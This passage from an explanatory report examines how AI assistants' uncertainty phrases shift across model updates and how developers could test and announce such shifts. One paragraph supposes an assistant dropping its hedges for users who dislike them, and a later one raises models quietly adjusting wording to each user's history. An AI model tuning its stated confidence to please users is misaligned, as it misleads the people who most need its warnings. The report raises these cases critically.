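Announcing the change could save users the time it would take them to detect it. Suppose an assistant's "probably" answers are right 90% of the time and an update lowers this to 60%. A user who sees a wrong answer has to decide whether it is bad luck or a sign of change. Each wrong answer is four times as likely after the update as before it (40% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds that the assistant has changed by four. Each right answer multiplies those odds by two-thirds.

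A user who starts out thinking there is a 2% chance of a change needs an average of 12 or 13 checked answers to reach even odds. A user who has read an announcement, and knows that about half of such updates affect hedging, starts at even odds. At the rate assumed in the previous section, one checked "probably" answer for every 20 questions, the announcement saves about 250 questions, or 25 days. The example assumes that the user knows what the new success rate would be. A real user would have to learn it, which would take more checked answers.

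Frequent announcements could also do harm. If most updates don't change how the assistant hedges, a user who started over after each announcement would throw away good evidence. But a user who learns slowly may never catch up. By the previous section's estimate, it takes three and a half months of ordinary use to notice a 15-point difference in what "probably" means, and Vasilyev found three changes in a single month across five chatbot configurations. Anyone who had adapted to the week when Opus 5 expressed more doubt would have had to reverse the adjustment a few days later.

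No published experiment appears to have tested whether announcing a change helps users relearn more quickly what an assistant's confidence means. Researchers could test this by changing the AI's confidence pattern halfway through Li and Steyvers' task and telling only some participants.

Existing findings concern trust rather than hedging. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes research in which merely telling users that a model had been updated helped restore their trust after it had failed. It also describes research in which users kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. Renewed trust is useful only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it, and a user who assumes that every update is an improvement may check the assistant's answers less when they most need checking.

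People can know that two models differ without knowing how. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs to keep diaries for two weeks. The users could switch openly between an old model and a new one, but they still formed conflicting theories about how the models behaved.

A more specific announcement might help more, but people can overreact to specific announcements too, as they did when Li, Yang and colleagues told them that an AI was overconfident. Telling users that an assistant "now expresses uncertainty more often" could lead them to dismiss its hedged answers, even if those answers had become more reliable.

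## Should an assistant's hedging be kept consistent, and how could that be checked?

If users take months to learn what an assistant means by "probably", the word has to keep its meaning for that long. Consistency could mean that answers marked "probably" are right equally often in every subject, for every user, in every version of the assistant, or across different companies' assistants. None of these requires an assistant to hedge equally often. An assistant that is more accurate on chemistry than on local history should say "probably" about fewer chemistry answers, as long as the answers it marks that way are right equally often in both subjects.

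No published study appears to have tested whether any such policy helps users. The evidence for each is indirect and comes from experiments on learning, tests of models without users, and research on how people interpret forecasts made by other people.

### Four kinds of consistency

Consistency across subjects has the strongest support. If "probably" means something different in each of five subjects, a user needs five times as many checked answers to learn it. Assistants are far from consistent in this way. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that how the models used uncertainty phrases depended heavily on subject and context. Stronger phrases went with right answers in some settings and with wrong answers in others.

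This kind of consistency is also the hardest to achieve, because the developer has to know how often the model is right in each subject. It conflicts with the sensible habit of hedging more when a mistake would be dangerous. If an assistant says "might" about a drug interaction when it is 90% sure and about a film director when it is 50% sure, the word has two meanings. The assistant could avoid this by choosing the phrase for the probability alone and putting the danger in a separate sentence, such as "Check with a pharmacist, because a mistake here could be serious."

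Each user learns separately, so an assistant could in principle use "probably" differently with each of them. Using it the same way with everyone has practical advantages, though. The company can publish what the assistant's phrases mean, and someone who forwards an answer to a colleague doesn't have to explain the assistant's habits. The disadvantage is that people whose usual understanding of these phrases is far from the average will misread the assistant until they learn its usage, and many may never learn it.

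Keeping an assistant's hedging consistent across versions preserves what users have already learned about it. People recovered slowly when their AI suddenly became less reliable, and a calculation shows that someone who had adapted to an overconfident AI would lose out if its hedging changed. The drawback is that the developer may have to keep a bad pattern of hedging.

The weakest case is for making all companies' assistants hedge alike. People can learn, to some extent, how two speakers hedge differently, and an assistant's users don't need its competitors to hedge the same way. But most participants in the gumball experiment with two speakers ended up with similar expectations of both, so a common standard would suit the way many people learn. Users could also apply what they learned from one assistant to another. Competing companies would have to agree on what "probably" means, and each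 would have to measure its own model's accuracy well enough to comply. A less accurate model could still meet the standard by using "probably" for fewer of its answers.

### When better calibration breaks what users learned

Users can learn what an assistant's hedges mean if it uses them consistently, even if the hedges are badly calibrated. An update that corrects the calibration then helps new users but misleads those who had adapted to the old usage.

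The case for correcting the pattern at once is that most users have probably not adapted to it. In the earlier calculation from Li and Steyvers' settings, replacing an overconfident AI with a well-calibrated one raised accuracy by 23 points for someone who took its confidence at face value and lowered it by 8 points for someone with the average participant's beliefs. The update would therefore raise average accuracy unless about 74% or more of users had adapted as far as the average participant, the share at which the loss (8 × 0.74) roughly equals the gain (23 × 0.26). Participants had adapted that far after 50 rounds with immediate feedback, and it would be surprising if three-quarters of an assistant's ordinary users had done the same.

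The effect of a correction also depends on its direction. When a company fixes an overconfident assistant, users who had learned to discount its phrases become too cautious and mostly waste time on unnecessary checks. When it fixes an underconfident one, users who had learned to trust its hedged answers start accepting mistakes. So there is little reason to delay correcting overconfidence, but a correction for underconfidence is worth announcing beforehand or making gradually.

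A simple learning rule shows what gradual change can achieve. Suppose "probably" answers used to be right 90% of the time, the figure falls to 75%, and a user acts on an answer unchecked only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. With each answer they check, the user closes a tenth of the gap between their reading and the true rate, on average. After *n* checks their reading is:

75% + 15% × 0.9ⁿ

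The user's trust in "probably" takes 11 checks to fall below 80%. At the earlier rate of one check for every five answers, the user has by then received 55 "probably" answers and trusted them too much.

If the company instead lowers the rate in three steps of 5 points and waits for users to catch up after each, the user's trust stays justified at 85% and at 80%. Only the last step takes the rate below the user's limit, and by then their reading is so close to 80% that one or two checks correct it. But thirty checks per step would take two months of use at ten questions a day, and until the last step new users would read "probably" too low. Gradual change also doesn't help people who never check.

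An announcement informs existing users only if they read it. A company could also let them keep the old version for some weeks, so they can choose when to start learning what the new version means by its hedges.

Both ways of easing the change assume that a developer can control fairly precisely how an assistant uses a phrase. This is difficult with current models, because a new model starts out using phrases in its own way.

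### Fixed tables and numbers

Some professions have tried to standardize what uncertainty phrases mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a table that matches phrases to probability ranges. US intelligence analysts have their own table.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | 90–100% | 80–95% |
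| "likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| "unlikely" | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| "very unlikely" | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The tables assign different probabilities to the same words. A 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report, so a company that wanted to adopt an existing standard would have to pick one.

Readers don't reliably follow either table. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports, and found that they read the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought their readings closer to the table. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the US intelligence table in a similar experiment with 924 people. With no table, 32% of readings on average matched the official meaning. When the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely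 (5–20%)", 66% did. Letting people open the table in a new window, or hover over the phrase to see the range, made no substantial difference.

An AI company that published its table on a help page should therefore expect few users to benefit. These were also single-session experiments with human forecasts, so they don't show whether regular readers gradually learn a table. The wide disagreement about what the US National Weather Service's common expressions mean suggests that many don't.

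A table may still help the assistant, since GPT-5.4 chose phrases very consistently in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' tests. But for ordinary questions, the assistant would first need a trustworthy probability to look up in the table.

Numbers beside the words help the reader more, and they make overconfidence easier to detect when an assistant changes. If answers marked "probably (80%)" are right 65% of the time, anyone who keeps count can show that the assistant is overconfident. If the assistant says only "probably", the company can always reply that it meant 65%. Numbers may also be quicker to learn, because they lie on one scale.

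Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers tended to prefer words and listeners tended to prefer numbers, although the preference varied with the subject. They warn that a number from a machine can suggest more precision than it has, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread it. Rounding reduces the false impression of precision, because people usually take "80%" as approximate but "82%" as exact. Rounding doesn't help if the number is wrong, and in the tests that compared seven models' phrases and numbers, the numbers were off by 17 points on average.

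### Training and prompting for faithful hedges

Another approach is to make the wording match the model's internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how well 16 models did this. One program split each answer into separate claims and scored how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated the model's confidence in each claim from its consistency with 20 more answers. The faithfulness of an answer with *N* claims is:

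1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Invented scores can show how this works for the paper's example sentence, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If the model's confidence in the first claim is 100% and the answer states it plainly, the gap is 0. If its confidence in the year is 90% but "possibly" sounds like 50%, the gap is 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8.

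Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on a version of this score that gives every level of confidence equal weight. Random wording would score about 0.5. The models' wording often sounded certain even when their confidence was very low. Telling them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, and the wording of the instruction mattered little.

The MetaFaith method has a language model write instructions that tell another model to reflect on its own confidence before it answers. Liu and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over those from a model simply asked to hedge. The method needs no retraining, so a company could add it to an existing product overnight, and regular users would experience it like any other update.

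Better faithfulness scores don't guarantee that an assistant's phrases are easier to learn. When Liu and Cohan later gave four models an instruction of this kind, the confidence levels behind different phrases moved closer together. A faithful assistant can still be wrong too often if its internal confidence is too high.

Conversely, methods meant to make a model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy can make its hedging less faithful. Liu and colleagues combined three such methods with a request to hedge. Two of them cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness on questions about obscure facts from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The third, which rescales confidence after training, made much less difference. These are older models, but a developer testing an update still can't assume that improving a model's numerical calibration has also improved its wording.

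An older design could make consistency across versions easier. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Mielke and colleagues in which a separate predictor estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right, and that estimate determines how confidently the model words the answer. A developer could improve the predictor in each version without changing the rule for choosing words. For example, "probably" might always mean an estimate of 70–85%. Better estimates would move some answers to other phrases, and the answers still marked "probably" would come closer to being right 70–85% of the time.

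This design would not remove the conflict entirely. If the old estimates were too high, users who had learned to discount them would still have to relearn when the assistant became better calibrated, but not merely because a new model tended to use different words. The design would also make gradual changes possible. It depends on estimates that are accurate in every subject, which are hard to produce, and I know of no major assistant that publicly documents using it.

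### Hedging for each user, and help with checking

An assistant could instead learn how each user reads its phrases. If one person takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 80%, an assistant that is 80% sure could say "very likely" to the first and "probably" to the second. Ulmer and colleagues propose research on this kind of personalisation. It would help people who generally read these phrases in unusual ways, because a pattern shared across users fits them worst.

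An assistant that adapts its wording to the user could also undo what the user learns. Suppose the assistant says "probably" when it is 85% sure, and the user reads the word as 75%. If both correct the whole gap at once, the user will read "probably" as 85% while the assistant uses it for 75%, and the misunderstanding will be as large as before. To avoid this, the assistant would have to adapt once, early on, and then keep the meaning fixed.

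Worse, the assistant might adapt its hedging to what users like. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment were less willing to use an AI that said "I'm not sure", although its hedges made their answers more accurate. An assistant that dropped its hedges for users who disliked them would please the people who most needed them.

Interfaces can reduce how much users have to learn. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built U-Lens, a system that picks out and ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, and gives the user background for judging each one and options for handling it. In an experiment, 18 people used both U-Lens and a simpler display of confidence cues. With U-Lens, they checked answers more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

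Nobody in that experiment had to learn a hedging pattern, and a user who always had such help might never need to. But someone who checks only the doubtful parts will see an unrepresentative rate of mistakes. An interface meant to teach users what "probably" means would also have to suggest checking a few randomly chosen parts.

### What developers' documents promise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. The model should use conversational language and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. For a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, the *Model Spec* suggests "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". It doesn't rank these phrases or assign them probabilities, so two versions of a model could use them very differently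 and both comply.

The same guidance called for more explicit expressions of uncertainty when the stakes are high, which can make hedging less consistent across subjects. It also had the lowest level of authority in the document, so a developer's or user's context could override it without an explicit instruction. OpenAI committed to being open about significant further changes to its models' behaviour in products such as ChatGPT, especially changes affecting people's rights, but this commitment may not cover a shift in what a model means by "probably".

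OpenAI has since revised the document, publishing a version organised around five values on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of these values, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer.

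Those two changes could conflict, depending on whether a hedge is treated as a matter of honesty or of style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, but describes several new pages on adjusting to a user's history, where possible without drawing attention to it. If models adjust their uncertainty phrases this way, "probably" could mean different things to different users without their knowing.

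Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the forms of honesty Claude is meant to have. Calibration is a different goal from stability, because each new version of a model could be better calibrated than the last and still require regular users to relearn what its uncertainty phrases mean.

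What models do may also not match their developers' stated aims. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America. The company can measure the gap with the tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which check how well models follow the Spec. But a test of whether a model hedges appropriately would not show whether it hedges the way its predecessor did.

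### A release test for "probably"

A company could check this before each update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) makes the closest existing proposal, intended for businesses that build products on other companies' models. The business defines measurable requirements for the model, runs repeated tests grouped by type of risk, and holds back any update that fails. The following version applies the idea to uncertainty phrases.

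The company starts with a fixed set of questions that have known answers, resemble what its users ask, and cover several subjects. It keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in a model's training data. Both versions answer every question under the same hidden instructions and settings that users will get, because changing the instructions or settings can change the hedging.

Next, a program splits the answers into claims and records which uncertainty phrase, if any, goes with each. The method has to stay the same for both versions, or the company could mistake a change in scoring for a change in the assistant. Liu and colleagues found that decisiveness scores from one set of scoring instructions had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, while scores from their own instructions reached 0.67.

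The company then works out how often the claims with each phrase are right. The table shows invented results for "probably".

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" answers | 400 | 500 |
| Right | 320 | 350 |
| Success rate | 80% | 70% |
| 95% interval | 76–84% | 66–74% |

The success rate has fallen by 10 points. The margin of error on that difference is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/400 + 0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 5.6 points

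The true fall is therefore probably between 4.4 and 15.6 points.

Finally, the company needs a limit beyond which it must tell users, say 5 points in either direction. It should release a version without telling them only if the whole interval lies within that limit. If it had to announce a change only when the test proved that the limit had been passed, it could avoid announcements by running small, careless tests. The new version fails the stricter rule, so the company has to correct it or tell users.

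This rule requires a large test. With 400 "probably" answers from each version, the margin would be 5.5 points even if nothing had changed, and no update could pass. With 1,400 from each, the margin would shrink to 3 points, and an assistant whose "probably" had not changed would pass about four times in five. If a quarter of answers contain the word, the test would need 5,600 questions per version. A user asking ten questions a day would take a year and a half to ask that many, but a company can run them automatically.

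The test can also show what changed. Suppose the 400 answers the old version marked "probably" are still marked that way, and 320 of them are still right. The other 100 are answers the old version marked "might", of which 30 are right. Then no answer has become worse, and Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score would show no problem. The only change is a lower threshold for "probably". Users could act on a notice that told them this: "This version says 'probably' about some answers that the previous one would have marked 'might'."

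The 5-point limit is a judgement, and a medical product might need a stricter one. Chishti and colleagues set their own limits by intuition, and they regard how to choose limits and how many times to repeat each question as open problems. Asking one question three times gives less information than asking three different questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The company should also check each main subject separately, since a rise in the success rate in science could cancel out a fall in law. But with only 50 "probably" answers in a subject, the margin of error around a 70% success rate is 13 points.

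### Catching changes nobody announced

Testing an assistant before each release won't catch changes in its behaviour between releases. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on three faults in 2025, one of which misdirected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at its worst. In their small trial with 25 programming prompts, Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, though ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure.

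Outsiders can watch for such changes without knowing the right answers. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had older models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and vocabulary range. They compared the full distribution of each feature, which can reveal a change even when the average stays the same. These simple measures were enough to tell models apart.

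The same method would work with counts of uncertainty phrases. A program could collect enough comments in a day to detect a shift as small as the week-long increase in Claude Opus 5's expressed doubt.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If ten phrases are tested daily at the usual 5% significance threshold, an unchanged assistant would set off at least one alarm on about 40% of days, assuming the phrases vary independently. Dima and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.5% per phrase, but that still leaves up to 18 false alarms a year. Requiring alarms on two consecutive days would cut them to about one a year but would miss changes that last only a day.

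An alarm of this kind detects a change in wording but can't show whether "probably" has become more or less reliable, so it is a signal to run the longer test again. A business that finds a real change may be able to stay on the old version if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, it can adjust its own instructions to the model, switch to another model, or warn its users.
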